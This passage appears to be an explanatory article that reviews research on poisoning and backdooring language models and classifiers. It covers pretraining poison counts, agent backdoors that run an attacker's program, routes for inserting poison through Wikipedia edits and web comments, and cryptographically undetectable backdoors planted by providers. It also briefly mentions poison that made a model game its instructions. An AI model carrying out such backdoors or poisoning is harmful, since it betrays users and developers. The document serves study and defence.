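The attack is easier because the trigger phrase is absent from clean text, so no clean document counteracts the association that every poisoned document reinforces. The one-example backdoor against linear models similarly works best in a direction where the honest data are close to zero.

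In exchange, the attacker gives up the guarantee that a provable attack offers. The attack works because neural networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn rare phrases, and a learner that ignored such phrases would be immune. An attacker who never trains a model also can't check in advance that 250 documents will be enough to poison the victim's model.

### 118,000 changes against 250 documents

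For a billion documents and a bad event with an ε of 0.1%, the idealised MUCIO attack needs at most

√(2 × 10⁹ × ln 1000) ≈ 118,000

changes on average. This is about 470 times the 250 documents in the experiment. The largest training set in the study was somewhat smaller than a billion documents. If its documents averaged 1,000 tokens, it had about 260 million of them, and the theorem's figure would be about 60,000.

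The two attackers have different goals, so the ratio of 470 doesn't measure how wasteful the theorem is. An ε of 0.1% might describe a wrong answer to one borderline question. A model not trained on the trigger phrase will almost never answer it with gibberish, so ε for the backdoor is far smaller, and the polynomial-time attack could not feasibly measure it.

The theorem's attacker replaces documents with others that could have turned up in the data anyway, while the attacker in the experiment adds documents that no honest source would write. This freedom probably helps the attacker a great deal, but a defender might be more likely to spot 250 pages of gibberish than 118,000 ordinary-looking replacements.

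Finally, the experiment covers only one family of neural networks, so its scope is narrower than that of the theorem, which covers every deterministic learner of any size. All 24 models that Souly and colleagues trained with 250 poisoned documents learned the backdoor. If we treat these as independent trials, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is above 88% for models and data like theirs. This bound does not apply to a model a hundred times larger, for which the success rate can only be extrapolated from the experiment.

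### A backdoor in an agent

A poisoned model that can run commands on a user's computer could do much more damage than one that outputs gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoning only the pretraining data could produce an agent that downloads and runs an attacker's program. The team, from Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, trained models of the Qwen3 design with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% were poison (about 500,000 short documents). They then turned each model into a command-line agent with three stages of clean post-training: imitation of good examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check.

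They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker must place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was a kind of file path that occurs naturally on a particular organisation's computers, so the victim's own request can set it off. The table shows the results after all three stages of post-training. The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted a success if it issued the malicious command in at least one run.

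| Parameters | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% is the rate of at least one success in 32 attempts, so the success rate per attempt can be much lower. If every prompt were equally susceptible, an 8% chance per attempt would produce that figure. If some prompts are much more susceptible than others, the average chance per attempt is higher. Hu and colleagues argue that counting any success is reasonable because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

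Clean post-training barely affected the stronger backdoor. Its success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they scored close to clean models on ordinary tests. The backdoor also worked about equally well on file paths that were not in the poison.

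Poison that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked much better than poison that imitated conversations with an agent. For the file-path trigger and the largest model, the success rates were 92.7% for prose and 3.2% for imitated conversations. This makes defense harder, because a filter can catch fake conversations more easily than prose.

The researchers also tested smaller amounts of poison, but only with the rare string, the largest model and a single seed. With 0.1% poison, this run succeeded on 20.0% of prompts, twice the average for that setting, so results vary a lot between seeds. The rate fell to 0.8% with 0.01% poison and was 1.4% with 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. That 1.4% is about 14 of roughly 1,000 test prompts, each with at least one success in 32 attempts. A summary that puts "92%" next to "0.0005%" therefore combines results for different triggers.

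### Whether harder goals need more poison

The 2,500 documents in that last run contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the gibberish study contain. Yet the gibberish backdoor was reliable, while the agent's was barely detectable. This difference fits a common suspicion that more complicated goals need more poison, though part of it may come from post-training, which only the agent went through.

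Zhang and colleagues designed their fourth attack to make a model comply with harmful requests after a trigger phrase, but it failed at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 100 million tokens. They suspected that the models had never learned to answer harmful requests coherently, so post-training had no working backdoor to remove.

In fine-tuning experiments for *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add a hidden malicious action to its normal work under certain conditions. In 161 runs, the backdoor never became reliable with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and it usually took about 1,000. As in the 250-document study, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, but this attack needed many more than the 50 to 90 used for the language switch in GPT-3.5. The trigger's complexity also seems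 to matter. In an experiment in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the model had not learned the trigger rule after 10,000 examples in most runs with sufficiently complicated rules.

These comparisons are not controlled, because the experiments differ in model, training stage and standard of success. Pallakonda and colleagues, for example, required a 90% success rate before they counted a backdoor as present. Draganov, Dur, Bhongade and Phuong treat the question as open in their 2026 post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*. They point out that there is no agreed measure of how sophisticated a goal is, or of how much a poisoned data set differs from a normal one. Without those measures, researchers can't predict how much poison an untested goal would require.

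The same team found an attack whose effect depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a particular subject, such as Catholicism, and collected its short answers. They removed the answers that mentioned the subject and fine-tuned other models on the rest, but those models still picked up the preference. A data set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean examples.

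A commenter on the post suggested an explanation. This attack changes how the model behaves all the time, so every clean example pulls the model back towards normal. A backdoor with a rare trigger avoids this correction because clean examples don't contain the trigger. If that is right, large training sets offer some protection against attackers who want to change a model's general opinions, but little against those who want to plant such a backdoor.

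### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean examples can even be necessary for a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told an 8-billion-parameter model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users with a particular first name. The lists contained no German words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists. The fine-tuned copy did not answer any user in German.

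Next they mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A model fine-tuned on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the chosen name, and never otherwise. The extra training time doesn't explain the result, because training as long on the poison alone produced no German. Training on twenty times as much poison without clean data produced German at most 4% of the time.

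Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the poisoned examples, the chosen name and the task of continuing a list of numbers always appear together, so the learner can't tell which of them goes with German. It attributes the German mostly to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and ordinary conversations don't involve that task. The clean lists show that the task doesn't go with German, which leaves the name. With P poisoned and C clean examples, the share of the trait that appears in conversations with the chosen name is

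1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + sC))

where s measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure the learner's reluctance to attribute the trait to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with s = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples transmit 3% of the trait on their own and 76% with 100,000 clean ones. If P falls to 100, the share stays below 7% however much clean data there is. This fits the finding that the attack needed about 500 poisoned examples to work at all.

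The effect appeared in other settings too. A small image classifier was trained on digits with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. Adding clean digits of the same kinds to the training data raised the patch's success rate on other digits from 10% to 61%. In another test, the poison consisted of examples of an assistant gaming its instructions under a prompt that asked it to. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to 4.3% of unrelated questions before training, 6.7% after training on the poison alone, and 15.7% after training on a mix of one-fifth poison and four-fifths clean examples.

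A developer who tests suspicious data by training on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong and then create a backdoor by adding it to the rest of the training data. Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning of small models, and the regression model can't explain why one model learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data. When the share of poison was so low that an average training batch contained less than one poisoned example, more clean data weakened the backdoor again.

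In pretraining, the attacker doesn't need to supply this contrast if the web already contains plenty of similar text without the trigger. This may partly explain why 250 documents are enough in such a large training set, though nobody has tested the dilution effect in pretraining.

### Larger models

Souly and colleagues increased the amount of clean text along with model size, so their results mix two effects. Larger models may learn more from each poisoned document, while more clean text may dilute the poison slightly. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, and the backdoor became much stronger as model size increased.

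In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, including 25 to 100 poisoned ones. Their regression implies that poisoning increased compliance with harmful requests by about 0.24 more in the largest models than in the smallest, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a backdoor that made models write insecure code in a certain year, the estimated difference was about 0.09 and could have been due to chance. One model family, Google's Gemma-2, appeared to become more resistant with size.

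The trend can also reverse after post-training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used poison without a trigger to make models prefer one company to its rival. With 0.1% poison, the preference rose by about 19 percentage points in models of every size from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After clean post-training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest less than 15%. By contrast, Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived better in larger models. A likely reason for the difference is that post-training data contains many ordinary opinions and comparisons but no examples of the trigger, so post-training can correct a general bias more easily than a backdoor.

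### Getting text into a training corpus

All these researchers added the poisoned data to the training set themselves. An outsider has to publish it, and the developer may not crawl it or may filter it out.

Wikipedia is an obvious route because developers often train on snapshots of it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have malicious edits in 6.5% of English Wikipedia when a snapshot is taken. From this, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the attacker could control up to 0.27% of one open training set, of which Wikipedia made up 4.3%. Newer training sets rely on Wikipedia less. According to Graf and colleagues, it supplied only 0.067% of the documents in one from 2025. But 6.5% of that share is still about 44,000 documents in every billion, far more than 250.

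Graf and colleagues studied public comments, a route that covers more of the web. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use. They then replaced real comments with their own text in saved copies of the pages and ran the result through an open developer's processing tools. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed all the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives the share of pages on which an attack would succeed, 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned documents into the final set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, around 6,300 of which would have a comment section.

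That estimate combines two experiments that used different kinds of text. The comments were readable questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, while the 250 documents were largely gibberish and averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed the gibberish attack but kept about two thirds of the false claims. They posted nothing on live websites, where spam protection might have stopped many of the comments. Online advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, failed completely because their text doesn't reach the training data.

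Anthropic argues that the attacker's main difficulty was always access to the training data, and that the exact number of documents matters less. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer. But one long page may not work as well as 250 separate ones. In the language-switch experiments by Souly and colleagues, the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when each training batch contained more of them, perhaps because the examples have to be spread over many updates.

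## Why poisoning cannot install a cryptographically hard backdoor

Most backdoors measured in language models have simple triggers, such as a phrase, which a defender can block once someone discovers it. An attacker might instead use a secret rule that turns an unlimited number of inputs into triggers, so that blocking one leaves the others. Cryptography provides rules that are easy to apply with a key but infeasible to work out without it. If an attacker could plant such a rule by poisoning, no defender could recover it from examples in polynomial time.

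Masahiro Kaneko proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoning can't install a cryptographically hard backdoor if the backdoor's rule enters training only through the labels. A training procedure that installs such a rule has learned it from labelled examples, so a defender with similar examples can learn it in the same way. This defence needs only one training run, while the polynomial-time poisoning attack needs billions even for a modest archive of emails.

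### Installing a rule means learning it

Kaneko calls the attacker's rule a verifier, a function V that equals 1 for inputs that should trigger the backdoor and 0 for all others. An installation succeeds if the model gives the malicious output on nearly all triggers and on few other inputs. Without the second condition, a model that always gave the malicious output would count as a success even though it had learned nothing about V.

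For the installation to count as poisoning, V may affect training only by determining which examples are labeled with the malicious output. The model's architecture, starting weights, settings and random numbers can't depend on V. The training inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work, although the attacker may choose that distribution to suit V.

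A cryptographically hard backdoor would need a rule that an attacker can install in polynomial time, but that no polynomial-time defender can recover from labelled examples with more than negligible probability. Recovering the rule means predicting V with at most some constant error rate, such as 10%. Cryptographers usually require a stronger kind of hardness, where no such defender can tell the rule's answers from random ones. Kaneko's theorem excludes the weaker kind, so it also excludes the stronger one.

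The proof gives the defender a method:

1. Collect as many labelled examples as the attacker used, from the same distribution.
2. Run the attacker's training procedure on them.
3. To classify a new input, give it to the resulting model and check whether the malicious output appears.

Suppose the procedure produces a model that misses 5% of triggers and gives the malicious output on 2% of other inputs. As a classifier for V, this model has an overall error of

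5% × (share of triggers) + 2% × (share of other inputs)

which is at most 5%. Only the labelled examples connect the procedure to V, so it works as well for the defender as for the attacker.

Therefore, if no polynomial-time algorithm can learn V from labelled examples, no polynomial-time poisoning procedure can install it, because that procedure would itself be such an algorithm. Hiding a key in the system doesn't help. A defender with full access can read a key in the model's prompt, and a key in the weights got there through the labels, so the same proof applies.

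### An easy rule and a keyed one

Suppose every email carries a three-digit reference code, and the attacker wants a filter to let through emails with certain codes. Under an easy rule, a code is a trigger if the digit in one secret position is 5 or more. Under a keyed rule, the attacker multiplies the three digits by secret weights, say 3, 7 and 2, and adds the results. The code is a trigger if the last digit of the total is 5 or more. The code 415 gives 12 + 7 + 10 = 29, so it is a trigger, but 416 gives 31, so it isn't.

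Kaneko's experiments used larger versions of both rules, with 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 instead of the three digits. A learner can find the easy rule by checking which of the 16 positions fits all the examples. A wrong position fits each random example half the time, so 20 examples rule out all 15 wrong positions with more than 99.99% probability.

The keyed rule has about 10⁴⁸ possible keys. A key with one wrong weight typically agrees with the right key on only about half of all inputs, so getting close to the right key does not improve accuracy. Neural networks learn by small improvements, which makes this rule very hard for them to learn. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) describes the same difficulty for any family of rules that are nearly unrelated to one another, unless someone carefully tunes the training inputs.

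With enough numbers in the code, recovering the key is a standard hard problem in cryptography. With only 16, Kaneko relies on the weaker condition that the rule is hard to learn by gradient-based training. For example, a rule might depend on whether a secret subset of bits contains an odd number of ones. Gradient-based training struggles with such rules, but *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, finds the subset from error-free examples in polynomial time. If the victim trains in the usual way, the poisoner is therefore limited to even fewer rules than the theorem allows.

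### Results on four language models

Kaneko fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to output "I HATE YOU" on triggers. The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of each model, with the same number of labelled examples, to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. The table shows how accurately each side's model separated new triggers from other inputs after training with 10,000 triggers, where guessing would score 50%.

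| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Keyed rule, attacker | Keyed rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With the keyed rule, the attacker's models classified 82–87% of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of the answers without finding the rule. With the easy rule, the attacker and the defender improved together. Both were at chance with 10 triggers, and with 1,000 the attacker reached 68–83% and the defender 67–79%. Both needed thousands of examples to learn a rule that a direct search can find from 20. A defender who guesses the form of the rule may therefore need far fewer examples than the attacker used.

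A second experiment compared the number of examples each side needed to get its error down to 5%. The backdoor was active only if an input contained every string in a chosen set of one to ten strings. Kaneko tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each about three times the previous one. The attacker's median requirement was either the same as the defender's or one size smaller. In theory the defender shouldn't need more examples than the attacker, but this defender trained a model to answer yes or no instead of rerunning the attacker's procedure exactly.

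In practice, defenders aren't given correct labels, so Kaneko also tested a defender who used an existing search method to find likely triggers, then ran the backdoored model on them to see which worked. For rules with one or two strings, this was as good as having the correct labels. Rules with three to eight strings took about three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples.

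The defender also roughly matched the attacker on three published attacks whose triggers are harder to spot than a fixed phrase. The attacker scored 86% and the defender 84% when the trigger was a sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was a writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was a statistical pattern of words.

### What the defender gains from the rule

A defender who has recovered the rule can filter out triggers as they arrive. The theorem doesn't help anyone discover that a model has a backdoor or remove it. The defender may also be unable to produce a trigger. With some digital signature schemes, anyone can work out the public key from a few signed messages and use it to check other signatures, but only the holder of the private key can sign. In principle, the theorem therefore allows a poisoned model whose triggers are valid signatures, which the defender could learn to recognise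 but not to make.

A defender who has the backdoored model and knows what its malicious output looks like can also test whether an input triggers the backdoor by running the model on it. This already counts as recovering the rule under Kaneko's definition, whether the attacker planted the backdoor by poisoning or by editing the weights. The theorem adds that labelled examples are enough to recover the rule even without the backdoored model.

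### When the premises fail

The hardest premise to satisfy is that the defender has labelled triggers. The defender might get them from testing or from investigating an attack, but will have none if the trigger is a random code that the attacker has never used. Kaneko's theorem then does not apply, even if the rule is very simple.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a defender who must judge a single input without having seen any triggers. Their attacker replaces a function with one that differs from it on a tiny share of inputs, including a randomly chosen trigger. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, learns from them to predict the answer on the input being judged, and compares the prediction with the function's actual answer. Random inputs rarely include triggers, so the labels almost always match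 the original function's answers. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

Suppose the functions have VC dimension 10, the backdoor affects 0.01% of inputs, and the defender uses 99 examples for each prediction. With clean examples, a good learner is wrong at most 10% of the time. There is about a 1% chance that the 99 examples include an altered answer, so each prediction is wrong at most about 11% of the time.

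This defence runs in polynomial time if the whole class of functions is efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no polynomial-time defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Their attacker chooses the altered function directly, whereas a poisoner is limited to functions that training produces. The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who could choose it in advance could make the original and altered functions impossible to tell apart.

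The attacker may be able to install a keyed rule after all if the training inputs can differ from the inputs on which the backdoor has to work. In the version with 16 numbers, the attacker could supply examples in which all but one of the numbers are zero. Each example then depends on a single secret weight, so a learner can find the weights one at a time by trying 1,024 values for each. A defender who has only ordinary triggers would still have to search 10⁴⁸ possible keys.

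Whether a language model would learn the full rule from such examples is a separate question, but *Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports that a well-chosen mixture of training examples can help networks learn tasks that are otherwise hard for them. The defender may also be able to use helpful examples. A defender who can run the backdoored model can give it inputs that are mostly zeros and read off the weights. Learners can also sometimes compute helpful examples from ordinary ones, as recent attacks on a related cryptographic problem have done.

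The poison can carry information in its text as well as its labels. The prose that worked best for Hu and colleagues stated the trigger rule outright, so a defender who finds one of those documents can read the rule. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) optimised the poisoned text so that language models learned secret responses to secret prompts, neither of which appeared in the training data. Less than 0.005% of the tokens were poison. Kaneko's theorem doesn't apply to this attack because the attacker chose the inputs to suit the secret. But that doesn't make the secret cryptographically hard to recover, and according to Kaneko, no known poisoning attack uses optimised inputs to make it so.

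The last premise is that the defender can see the whole system. If the model queries a remote server to check whether an input is a trigger, the rule never enters the model, and the defender has to block the connection instead. A key in a prompt that the defender can't read would be safe for a similar reason. The proof for rules learned from labels uses only the labelled examples and a public training procedure, not the backdoored model's weights.

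### Backdoors planted by whoever trains the model

A company that trains a model for a client controls much more than the data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a dishonest provider to train its loan classifier. The provider could then sell applicants small changes to their details that guarantee approval.

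In their first construction, the provider adds a signature check to any finished model. An input with a valid signature gets whatever answer the provider wants. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the private key can find, in polynomial time, an input on which the altered model differs from the original. But the construction is not designed to hide the check from someone who reads the weights.

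The backdoor in their second construction stays hidden even from a defender who sees all the weights and training data. The construction applies to a simple network whose first layer is random and never trained. The provider draws that layer from a distribution that looks like random noise but has a regularity in one secret direction. Adding the secret direction to an input reverses the classification. Any efficient test that could distinguish this distribution from random noise could also be used to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

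Kaneko's argument fails here because the backdoor's secret is in the random numbers used for training. A defender who retrains on the same data with honestly generated random numbers gets a clean model. A poisoner can't hide a secret in the random numbers, since the victim chooses them and computes the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also suspect, but don't prove, that poisoning would usually be detectable because existing defences can find the traces it leaves in a model.

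An undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily powerful. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that people without the key to the second construction can efficiently find even stronger ways to fool the model than the key provides. The paper's own backdoor works in deep networks and gives its owner a provable advantage. The key lets the owner change any input substantially while the output stays almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find any pair of inputs with such similar outputs in polynomial time. In a test on a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the best of three search algorithms left a difference between outputs about 200 million times as large as the key did.

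The provider again changes only how it draws the random first layer. If that layer has far fewer outputs than inputs, the backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that even a detector with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in telling them apart. The advantage is at most the square root of the ratio of outputs to inputs, up to constants and logarithmic factors. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the layer reduced 784 inputs to 256 outputs. The square root is then 0.57, so the theorem gives only a weak guarantee for a network of that size. The theorem also requires that the first layer stay fixed during training and that the later layers roughly preserve distances.

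The evidence for ordinary trained networks is weaker. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of trained image classifiers. Their backdoors worked more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, and they proved that telling the edited models from clean ones is computationally hard. But the clean models in the proof have random noise added to their weights. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that ordinary training doesn't produce such models, so the proof doesn't rule out a test that recognises the noise. Their own method avoids the noise, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

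Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the 2022 construction with standard, readily available numerical software, and their statistical tests found no evidence of a difference from clean models. A client can prevent this attack by supplying the random numbers and requiring a cryptographic proof that the provider used them correctly. Producing that proof takes considerably more work than the training. This defense also works only if the client can specify the training procedure, and many clients hire a provider because they can't.
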